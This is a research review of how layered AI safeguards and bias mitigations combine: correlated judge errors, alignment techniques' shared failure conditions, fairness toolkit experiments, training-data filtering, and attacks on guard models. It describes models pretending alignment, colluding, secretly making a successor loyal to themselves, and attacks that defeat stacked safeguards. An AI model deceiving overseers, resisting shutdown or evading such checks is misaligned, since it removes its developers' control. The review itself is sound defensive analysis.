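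Two methods may also rely on the same or similar language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model judging another's answers tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Using models from different companies only partly solves this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculates that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. The task was not about harm, and the panel decided by majority vote, so the two-vote figure doesn't directly show how often several filters would all miss the same harm.

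Finally, some cases are hard for every method. Littlewood and Strigini use a version of the formula that makes this visible:

joint miss rate = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the two methods' chances of missing a given case, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the averages of those chances over all cases. The last term, the covariance, is positive when cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other.

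Suppose three quarters of abusive messages are open insults and the rest are ironic. Two filters each miss 5% of the insults and 65% of the ironic messages, or 20% of all abuse. Even if their misses are independent within each type, the pair misses about 11% of all abuse, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were independent overall. If the second filter instead misses 25% of the insults and 5% of the ironic messages, it still misses 20% of all abuse, but the pair misses less than 2%, below the 4% for independent misses.

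Littlewood and Strigini call this approach tailored diversity, in which each defence is strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. It requires miss rates for each type of case rather than an overall average. Keeping development teams apart, or making them use different designs, is easier but less targeted. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that the two best single methods may not form the best pair. Yang found an example of this. Adding a set of rules for cloud computing lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an action sent to a human reviewer as missed, but the added rules caught nothing that the existing rules and any three of the judges had together let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, but it caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

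It is uncertain how much of the correlation between judges comes from the difficulty of the cases. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions to difficulty. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on the method of calculation, though this is a different quantity from the one Kohli measures. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing one judge with another won't help much.

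General scores of how much methods differ are a poor guide to which ones to combine. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten such scores, including the correlation between errors. Across 14,700 teams of three classifiers tested on breast cancer data, the scores only weakly predicted how much a team would improve on its best member. Those teams also combined their members' answers rather than letting any one member flag a case. For checks that can each block a reply, it is safer to run them on the same cases and count the misses they share, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did for seven chatbot safeguards.

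### Do alignment techniques share their failures?

Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. They focus on catastrophic harm from very capable systems, so they can't count joint misses in existing data. Instead, they examine the conditions under which each of seven techniques might fail and look for overlaps.

They consider seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to accept the trade-offs that safety requires. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. Several AI systems may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

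| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | Capability jumps, pretence, narrow training, answers that are hard to judge, poor carry-over |
| AI feedback | A model rates answers using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
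| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, narrow training, answers that are hard to judge, poor carry-over; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Pretence, poor carry-over |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, and a new model learns from the results | Cost, poor carry-over |
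| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |

Dung and Mai conclude that it would be risky to rely on human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training together. These are the easiest techniques to add to current models, but they share nearly all their failure conditions. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair because they share only one failure condition, poor carry-over. Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others. This follows from the formula, provided the technique with unusual weaknesses works at all.

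The comparison is weaker evidence than a measured correlation because it contains no probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model learns to pretend. If two techniques always fail when that happens, the chance that both fail this way is 10%. If each instead fails one time in five, independently of the other, the chance is 0.4%. The table would look the same in both cases. Cost also differs from the other conditions, since it could keep a company from ever using a technique but would not make the technique fail in use.

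The paper is inconsistent on some of these judgements. According to its text, iterated amplification may be prone to pretence and collusion, but its table lists the technique as safe from both. The table also lists poor carry-over as a weakness of representation engineering, while the discussion treats the technique as free of it. Some combinations are also impractical, because debate and iterated amplification rely on a model acquiring its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas companies now teach most abilities first.

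Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that several similar training techniques provide several layers of protection, but it doesn't show that a toolbox with monitoring and outside audits would fail in the same way.

### When methods interact, and when nobody acts on a warning

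The formula describes two methods that judge the same input side by side. Mitigations often work in sequence, and one can change what reaches the next. For example, safety training might remove a model's most blatant harmful replies and leave the subtle ones. An output filter that caught 80% of harmful replies before the training might catch only 40% afterwards. The product would still be safer, but a developer who multiplied the old miss rates would overestimate the improvement.

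Combining safeguards can also produce more false alarms than their individual rates suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from the individual rates of seven safeguards that the complete set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83% when they ran it. Attackers can search for inputs that every safeguard misses, so a low joint miss rate on ordinary test cases offers little assurance against them.

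Someone must also act on a check's warning for it to prevent harm. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Five of the study's conclusions reverse depending on whether these 47 are counted as caught or missed, and Yang had no data on what a reviewer would have done.

Suppose two independent checks each miss 20% of harmful cases. Together they flag 96%. If staff act on half of the flags, they stop 48% of the harm. Adding a third check of the same quality would raise that to just under 50%, while acting on three quarters of the flags from the first two checks would raise it to 72%.

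More checks may even make people less inclined to act. Reason observed in 1990 that managers often explain away bad news about safety and cite existing safety devices and procedures to support their position. The people who receive a warning can also overrule it, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering GPT-4o update.

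## Experiments on predictive models: fairness toolkits and combined bias mitigation

Predictive models are the easiest AI systems to test combinations of methods on, because their errors are easy to count. Researchers can add or remove a mitigation, rerun the model on the same people, such as a set of loan applicants, and see what changed. Most of these experiments concern bias, where a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another or gives one group fewer favourable decisions.

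### A session with Microsoft's toolbox

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on 1,000 people and knows which of them would repay. The model is right about 900 people (90%), but it is wrong about 48 of the 800 people in group A (6%) and 52 of the 200 in group B (26%).

The bank's engineers load the model and the test data into Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard. One of its tools, Error Analysis, searches for groups for which the model makes unusually many mistakes. It might pick out all of group B or a narrower group, such as self-employed people in group B. Fairlearn compares groups that the engineers choose, usually by sex, race or age, and computes how approvals and mistakes differ between them.

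Error Analysis and Fairlearn can find different problems. If the model were wrong about 10% of the people in group A and 10% in group B, neither group's error rate would stand out in Error Analysis. But the mistakes in group A might all be loans to people who default, while those in group B might all be refusals of people who would have repaid. Fairlearn would show this if the engineers compared these two groups using a metric that separates the two kinds of mistake.

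InterpretML and DiCE help explain the predictions. InterpretML estimates how much each input, such as income, affects the model's decisions overall or its decision about one person. DiCE looks for small changes to an application that would reverse the decision. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, Taylor would have got a loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. This explains how the model works, but cancelling two cards might not make Taylor more likely to repay.

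The dashboard doesn't repair the model, so engineers then use the toolbox's mitigations library and tracker. Microsoft demonstrated the whole cycle on a model that uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model was wrong about 21.1% of people overall, 38.9% of married people, and 58.1% of married people with more than 11 years of education, which is worse than random guessing. A possible reason is that most people in the dataset earn less than $50,000, but most people in this last group earn more.

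Microsoft's researchers tried three repairs, each of which added examples of high earners to the training data:

- Balancing high and low earners across the whole dataset raised overall accuracy by about 4% and helped both married and unmarried people.
- Balancing married and unmarried people separately raised overall accuracy by 0.4%, but accuracy for unmarried people fell by 9%. Most unmarried people in the data really did earn less, and the new training data hid this.
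- Balancing only the married people worked better than balancing everyone, and accuracy for unmarried people did not fall.

Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen the second repair as a small improvement. But the session is weak evidence for the toolbox as a whole, because Microsoft chose the example and the model had only five decision trees. The software's default is 100, and a model with the default number might have left less to repair.

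The dashboard also works only with data in tables and displays at most 5,000 records. A group that makes up one in 500 applicants would appear about ten times, which is too few for a reliable error rate.

### Two fairness metrics that can disagree

Engineers have to decide what counts as fair before they can repair the loan model. Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

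P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B)

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the loan. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay (Y = 1):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B)

In practice, researchers report the gap between the two sides. The bank's results might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
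| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| People who would repay | 480 | 120 |
| Mistaken refusals | 24 | 26 |
| Mistaken approvals | 24 | 26 |
| All approvals | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Approvals among people who would repay | 456 of 480 (95%) | 94 of 120 (78%) |

The model satisfies demographic parity exactly, because it approves 60% of each group. But it rejects 22% of the reliable borrowers in group B and only 5% of those in group A, so it fails equal opportunity by 17 percentage points.

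If the bank now lowers the score that people in group B need for a loan, it approves 20 more people who would repay and 24 more who would default. Equal opportunity then holds, since the model approves 95% of reliable borrowers in both groups. But it approves 82% of group B and 60% of group A, a demographic parity gap of 22 points. Total mistakes rise from 100 to 104.

Neither metric suits every purpose. Equal opportunity makes sense if the bank can trust its records of who repays. In hiring, the record of who was a "good employee" may be the opinion of a prejudiced manager, and a model can satisfy equal opportunity while repeating that prejudice. Many studies also use equalised odds, which requires equal opportunity and also that the model approve the same share of people who would default in each group.

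### Repairs before, during and after training

Reweighting changes the training data. It gives each record a weight according to the person's group and label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose the bank trained its model on 1,000 older records, which label 480 of 800 people in group A and 80 of 200 in group B as good risks. If group B had the same share of good risks as the whole sample, 56%, it would have 112, so reweighting counts each of its 80 good risks as 1.4 people and each of its bad risks as about 0.73. If the share of good risks in the records were the same in both groups, every weight would be 1 and reweighting would change nothing, even if the model made far more mistakes about group B.

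Exponentiated gradient reduction works during training. Engineers set a fairness constraint, such as an equal opportunity gap of at most five points, and the algorithm searches for the most accurate model that meets it. It trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty for mistakes that widen it, and trains again. Each decision then comes from one of these models, chosen at random, so two people with identical applications could receive different answers.

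Engineers change thresholds after training, leaving the model as it is and setting a separate passing score for each group, as the bank did above. This is quick, but the bank must know each applicant's group, and the law may forbid using that information in lending.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the advantages of each approach. Changing the data works with almost any model, though often with no guarantee about lost accuracy. Methods used during training typically give the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Adjusting finished predictions avoids retraining. Using all three seems sensible because their strengths differ. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) reports that credit-approval projects on GitHub have collectively used all three.

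### Cascaded Debiasing: 60 configurations

In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) ran an early large test of combined bias mitigations. They used nine mitigations from IBM's AIF360 toolkit, of which two change the data, four work during training and three adjust predictions. They tested 60 configurations: each mitigation alone, 50 combinations of two or three, and a model without any mitigation.

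They applied these to four public datasets covering US census incomes, German credit records, defendants in a Florida county, and customers of a Portuguese bank. The model was always a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs. They scored it on nine fairness metrics and two performance measures, accuracy and the F1 score. The F1 score falls when a model misses positive cases or labels negative ones as positive.

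In aggregate, combining mitigations gave fairer but less accurate results. The share of results with a gap between groups below one percentage point rose from 2% with no mitigation to 12% with three. But a single mitigation gave fairer results than two in 44% of comparisons. Three mitigations were no fairer than two overall, and they performed worse on accuracy and F1 in 75% of comparisons.

Ghai and colleagues also note that combinations dominate the top ten for most fairness metrics. For example, they fill nine of the top ten places for consistency, which measures whether similar people receive the same prediction. This is weak evidence that combining helps, because combinations made up 50 of the 60 configurations, so ten chosen at random would include about eight. Combinations also fill nine of the bottom ten places for consistency.

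One three-step combination ranked first of the 60 configurations for demographic parity but last for consistency, and it appeared in the bottom ten more often than any other. Changing only its last step produced the configuration that appeared in the top ten most often.

Predictions got worse for some groups after mitigation. With three mitigations, the average F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged group and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged group, so the gap between them doubled. A gap can also narrow because the better-off group does worse. In the census data, 13 configurations narrowed the gap in false negatives (high earners whom the model classed as low earners), but 10 of them made these errors more common among men, women or both.

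The paper argues that combining mitigations weakens the trade-off between fairness and performance, because the correlation between F1 and the demographic parity gap fell from 0.68 with no mitigation to about zero with three. But the 0.68 is based on 12 results, three from each dataset, so it may mostly reflect differences between the datasets.

A more serious problem is that they ran every mitigation at its default settings. Many mitigations can be set to give up more accuracy for more fairness. A single mitigation at a stronger setting might have done as well as two, but they didn't test this.

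### Two tests from 2026

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, addressed this problem by comparing methods across a range of settings and measuring how much accuracy remained at each level of fairness. They designed one method that works during training and another that adjusts a finished model's output, and tested both on Brazilian exam records and US income data. To combine the two, they trained a model until its fairness gap fell below a chosen level, then adjusted its predictions to reduce the gap further.

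The combination slightly outperformed both methods in some cases, but its results mostly fell between those of the two methods alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that training can change how the model represents people internally, while adjusting the output leaves any bias in that representation unchanged.

The experiment's design may also have contributed, because both methods aim at the same theoretical optimum under the same fairness constraint, and this left the adjustment little to correct. The researchers also stopped the training method early to make room for the adjustment, so an intermediate result is unsurprising. The experiment is good evidence against adding a second method for the same gap, but weaker evidence about methods that address different causes.

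In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested that possibility with 12 mitigations and seven types of model. They first created datasets of artificial patient records, each with a known bias, such as too few patients from one group or wrong labels in borderline cases. They then used the records of 11,160 real patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to predict who would have a stroke within two years. They developed the models on patients from six US states and tested them on later patients from five others. The groups were combinations of race and gender, such as Black women.

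| Result | Single mitigations | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data: average change in the equalised odds gap | −1.8 points | −3.3 points |
| Stroke data: average change in the equalised odds gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Stroke data: runs in which the gap narrowed | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Stroke data: average change in AUROC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

(AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

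On the artificial data, combinations narrowed the gap nearly twice as much as single mitigations. On the stroke data, they narrowed it slightly more often than single mitigations did, but on average they widened it considerably. One of the best combinations, reweighting together with a group of models trained on balanced samples, still cut one model's gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points with almost no loss of performance.

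A developer who responded to these results by trying many combinations and keeping the best would need to confirm the choice on new patients, because the best of many results is partly luck and these groups were small. The test set included 679 Black patients. If they had strokes at the same rate as everyone else, there would be about 50 strokes among the men and about 50 among the women, so catching one more or one fewer would change either group's share of strokes caught by two percentage points.

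### Do better-off groups pay for fairness?

Studies of image and text models had found that bias mitigation often "levels down", lowering performance for the advantaged group without helping anyone else. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in models that use tabular data. They tested eight mitigation methods on five datasets and four types of model, and repeated each test 20 times.

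In the 256 tests that concerned one characteristic, such as sex, the number of favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 64% of tests and fell significantly in 3%. For the advantaged group, it fell significantly in 52% and rose significantly in 7%. So mitigation usually helped the disadvantaged group, but it often left the advantaged group worse off.

Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, which is a little too strong. A zero-sum change would keep the number of favourable predictions the same, but with MirrorFair, the mitigation they consider the best available, the share of people who received one rose by 2.3 percentage points.

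A further experiment applied MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the advantaged group lost nothing, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The share of favourable predictions rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 under ordinary MirrorFair. For a bank, that difference would mean ten more loans per 1,000 applicants, which may be impossible with a fixed budget. The demographic parity gap was significantly larger than with ordinary MirrorFair in half of the 32 tasks. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the aim is to close the gap or to help the people who are worse off.

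Ghai and colleagues found that the disadvantaged group's F1 score fell the most. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because an unjustified approval lowers F1 but counts as a favourable prediction. The disadvantaged group's rate of unjustified favourable predictions rose in 61% of Chen and colleagues' tests, and they treat this rise as a benefit to the group. That is reasonable from the point of view of a defendant who is wrongly predicted not to reoffend, but a person who gets a loan they can't repay may end up worse off.

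### Where the methods stand now

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared eight established bias mitigations with eight methods in which a language model reads a description of each person and makes the prediction itself. The established mitigations left demographic parity gaps 48% smaller on average, and their accuracy was 11% higher. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The conclusion held for GPT-5 and three other larger models on two of the six tasks, but stronger language models have appeared since.

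The study is also useful for comparing the established methods with one another. These are averages over its six tasks, which cover income, reoffending and credit:

| Mitigation | How it works | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15 points | 11 points | 77% |
| Correlation tuning | Changes the training data to weaken the link between group and label | 6 | 3 | 77% |
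| Adversarial debiasing | Penalises the model in training if a second model can guess the person's group from its predictions | 10 | 12 | 77% |
| Equalised odds processing | Adjusts finished predictions | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| MAAT | Combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness | 9 | 5 | 77% |
| MirrorFair | Combines models trained on the original data and on a copy with the groups swapped | 10 | 6 | 77% |

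MAAT and MirrorFair each combine several models, yet on average they left larger gaps than correlation tuning, which only changes the data. Neither includes correlation tuning, so this comparison doesn't directly test stacking. It does show that a good single method can beat a more elaborate one without losing accuracy.

### Why the results differ

The choice of metric explains many of the disagreements. When Li and colleagues used adversarial debiasing to make income predictions fairer to women, the demographic parity gap fell from 18 to 5 points, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 10 to 22. Researchers who reported only one of these metrics could reach opposite conclusions about the method, depending on which they chose.

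Results also depend on the dataset. When the same researchers used adversarial debiasing to reduce two gaps between men and women in predictions of reoffending, both grew. In the credit data, the gap between men and women started at only two points, so no mitigation could reduce it much.

Finally, a combination helps only if its parts correct different problems. Souligne and colleagues knew what was wrong with their artificial data because they had put the faults there, and many of their combinations included a suitable repair. Developers working with real data have to find the faults themselves. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) warns that developers who pick a mitigation without looking for the source of the unfairness may intervene at the wrong point and hide the real problem. In the loan example, if the bank had recorded group B's incomes incorrectly, a lower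 threshold for that group would close the equal opportunity gap, but the model would still judge people by the wrong incomes.

Mitigations used in sequence can also undo one another. For instance, reweighting might raise group B's scores enough to close the gap. If the bank then applied the lower threshold it had chosen for group B's old scores, it would approve too many people who default.

### What benchmark datasets leave out

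Most of these experiments reuse the same few datasets. The census data dates from 1994, and the German credit dataset contains 1,000 people, so a typical test set has 300 or fewer. Using the same data makes studies easier to compare, but a method that works on these datasets may not work on others.

Measured bias also depends on the makeup of the test set. Earlier studies of language models as predictors often used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable labels. When Li and colleagues replaced such a test set with one that kept the real proportions, the average demographic parity gap more than doubled, so a balanced test would be of little use to a bank whose applicants are 80% group A.

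A benchmark also includes the outcome for every person in it, whereas a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank therefore can't tell which refusals were mistaken, such as the 26 in group B, and can't calculate the equal opportunity gap for its actual applicants.

The bank could find them by approving a random sample of the people the model would refuse and seeing how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers would take on debts they can't pay, so it would have to keep both the sample and the loans small.

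## Experiments on language models: data filtering, safety training and output filters together

Researchers can afford to compare a language model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data if both models are small. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Alignment Pretraining* that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch. Several teams have made such comparisons. Others have added safeguards to finished models and measured the effect of each safeguard alone and of all of them together.

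### How the three layers work

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to forge a doctor's prescription. Data filtering may have left the model without the details, safety training may make it refuse, and a guard model may block the request or the reply.

Developers filter the data before pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. The fastest filter removes every document that contains words on a blocklist. This also removes harmless text, because a word like "pathogen" appears in advice about kennel cough as well as in articles about biological weapons. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, assesses the whole document but takes longer to run. Developers can save time by running it only on the documents that the blocklist flags.

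Safety training mostly happens in post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and may also use direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and adjusts the model so that the better answer in each pair becomes more likely. The model keeps what it learned in pretraining, so later training can bring harmful answers back. Circuit breaking, a more drastic technique, is meant to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text and leave that activity unchanged for harmless text.

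A guard model is a separate model that judges what goes into or comes out of the main one. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a guard that reads each request first and writes a short verdict, such as "unsafe" and "violence". An ordinary program then extracts the label so that the rest of the system always receives it in the same form. Another guard can check the reply. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives Llama Guard and Constitutional Classifiers as examples of guards that judge both requests and replies. Because a guard is outside the main model, it can still block a reply when a user gets the main model to answer a request it should have refused. But it may let through a harmful request that sounds innocent.

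### Deep Ignorance: filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The blocklist came from key terms that a language model had picked out in 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. In the milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and kept nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

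The researchers then tested the models' dangerous knowledge indirectly, using harmless biology questions. A model can get 46% of the original questions right without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and added a test in which the model couldn't compare the answers.

The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test, and their general knowledge did not suffer. Circuit breaking, applied to an unfiltered model, did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the second test. A developer could therefore use either method for ordinary questions.

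The safeguards differed much more once someone retrained the model. Retraining is a particular danger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The filtered models still did badly after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used only Wikipedia text.

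O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They expect getting good training material to be the greater obstacle, because the biology collection they used belongs to a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information it finds in the prompt. A chatbot with a search tool could look up what the filter removed. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a research summary containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, while models with circuit breaking often failed even when given the answer.

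| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Works | Works | About the same |
| Prompts with sample questions and answers | Helps somewhat | Works better | Better than filtering alone |
| Direct changes to the model's internal activity | Mixed | Mixed | More resistant |
| Further training on biology | Works | Fails | At most slightly better than filtering alone |
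| The answer is in the prompt | Fails | Works | Works |
| Further training, then the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the last row, the two complementary layers failed against an attacker who could both train the model further and give it a research summary. The further training presumably disabled the circuit breaking, and the summary then supplied what the filter had removed.

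The team also tried to strengthen filtering by adding documents with false biology to the training data. The models may have relearned the real facts a little more slowly, but the documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

This is strong evidence about filtering, because the models differed only in their data and safeguards. It is weaker evidence about real danger, because the models were small and had no chatbot training, and a quiz measures factual knowledge, not whether someone could carry out an attack with the model's help.

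### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies. For example, a model can't recite a laboratory procedure it has never read, but it can lie without having read a guide to lying. The researchers also mention earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models less resistant to adversarial prompts.

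Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on many stories about deceitful AI systems may learn to behave like them, so they tested whether filtering could reduce this tendency. They used models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and a blocklist with terms such as "HAL 9000", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents.

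They also tried adding examples of AI systems behaving well. Language models wrote millions of documents in which an AI system faces a temptation, such as a chance to avoid shutdown, and does the right thing. These documents made up about 1% of the training data.

The test was a set of scenarios with a good and a bad option. In one of them, the AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself instead of its developers. The table gives the share of bad choices:

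| Training data | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4% | 16% | 7% |

Before post-training, filtering alone reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, good examples alone reduced them to 9%, and using both reduced them to 4%. After post-training, most of the extra benefit of filtering was gone. Among models with good examples, the filtered one did two points better with the instruction and two points worse without it. The good examples still cut bad choices from 35% to 13%.

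The size of this effect calls for caution because the researchers had generated roughly 2,800 good examples for each of these scenarios, so the training resembled the test. But on 1,503 held-out questions, for which they wrote no documents, the rate before post-training also fell, from 40% to 6%. The models had evidently learned more than the answers to particular questions, although both sets of questions came from writing about AI safety.

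After post-training, the model with good examples made bad choices 13% of the time, up from 9%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mainly covered toxic language and help with dangerous requests, and the test, which covered deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at deception and the pursuit of power might have made the good examples less necessary. OLMo 3, a public model of about the same size that had not seen these documents, made bad choices 15% of the time.

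Neither layer protected the models from bad training later. The researchers trained their four main models further on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and all four, including the filtered model and the one with good examples, began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

### Safety notes in both phases of training

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, also changed the pretraining text, but they taught the model to judge it. They divided each document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small guard model to label each one "safe", or "unsafe" with a category such as violence. They inserted the label after the passage and, if it was unsafe, added a signal to stop writing. In post-training they added the same kind of notes to the example answers. The finished model therefore checks its own reply as it writes and can stop partway through.

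The main experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters. To find out what the notes in pretraining contributed, the researchers compared this model with one that had seen notes only in post-training:

| | Notes in post-training only | Notes in both phases |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses the model recognised (recall) | 80.4% | 91.2% |
| Flagged responses that really were unsafe (precision) | 97.8% | 94.9% |

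Out of 1,000 unsafe responses, the second model would miss 88 instead of 197, but it would also raise about 30 more false alarms. That is a good trade-off for most chatbots, though it would be worse in real use, where unsafe responses are much rarer than in a test.

The model that had seen notes in both phases was also less likely to stop checking itself under attack. But this advantage may shrink as models grow, because the model that saw notes only in post-training improved rapidly and closed part of the gap over the sizes the team tested, up to 4 billion parameters. The main model may also have learned the mistakes of the small guard model that wrote the notes.

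The same paper shows why filtering harmful behaviour is difficult. The researchers trained a very small model on texts about an invented miniature world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text explaining how to cause a harmful effect but kept ordinary warnings about side effects. The model could still work backwards from "drug B causes heart failure" to a harmful answer. It gave such answers to 31% of adversarial prompts, and to 43% of harmful requests after further training on harmless data.

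Removing the warnings as well brought both figures close to zero. But accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%, because the model could no longer answer questions about dangerous side effects. When the researchers kept the warnings and added safety notes to the filtered data, harmful answers fell to 8% and 2%, and accuracy was 75%. In this small world, filtering and safety notes together worked much better than filtering alone.

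Li and colleagues found that adding safety notes to pretraining still helped a lot after post-training, whereas Tice and colleagues found that removing data from pretraining added little. But the good examples that Tice and colleagues added, which taught the model something, kept most of their effect, as the safety notes did. Li and colleagues also used the same notes in both phases, so post-training reinforced what pretraining had taught. The tests differed too, since Tice and colleagues counted a model's own bad choices and Li and colleagues measured how well a model recognised unsafe text.

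Safety notes fail when the developer can't control a model's further training or how it starts its replies, which is where filtering works best. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment, harmful further training led to unsafe answers in 7% of cases when the developer mixed in a little safety data and controlled how the model started each reply, and in 79.5% of cases without those measures. A company that releases an open-weight model loses this control, so it would need to filter dangerous facts out of the training data whether or not it also used safety notes.

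### Seven safeguards around one model

Filters and guards that work on a finished model are easier to test because researchers can switch them on and off without retraining the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chatbot with weak safety training, and tested them with 100 harmful requests. They measured three things that are easy to confuse.

First, the researchers tested whether two safeguards fail on the same behaviours. They attacked each safeguard with adversarial prompts adapted to it and recorded which of the 100 requests led to a harmful answer. Second, they tested whether two safeguards fail on the same inputs when both receive identical prompts, which is what the formula for joint misses describes. Third, they measured how often attacks on the assembled stack succeed.

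To compare behaviours, they needed to know how much agreement to expect without safeguards, so they attacked the unprotected model three times. The attacks succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62, mainly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

No pair of safeguards could be shown to fail together more often than this baseline. The highest correlation between two safeguards was 0.646. Two attacks on a model with no safeguards agree almost as much, and this baseline varied by 0.094 between pairs of attacks, so the 0.646 alone does not show that the two safeguards shared a weakness.

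The next table shows how often the adversarial prompts succeeded against each safeguard alone, and how many harmless requests went unanswered. The second set of prompts came from a much smaller effort, so the two middle columns are not comparable.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success, first set | Attack success, second set | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
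| Guard model | Judges the prompt and the reply | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Majority vote | Runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | Looks for signs of harm in the middle of the network | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token check | Blocks unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Looks for signs of harm near the start of the network | 75% | 21% | 15% |
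| Refusal instruction | Tells the model to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 7% | 39% |

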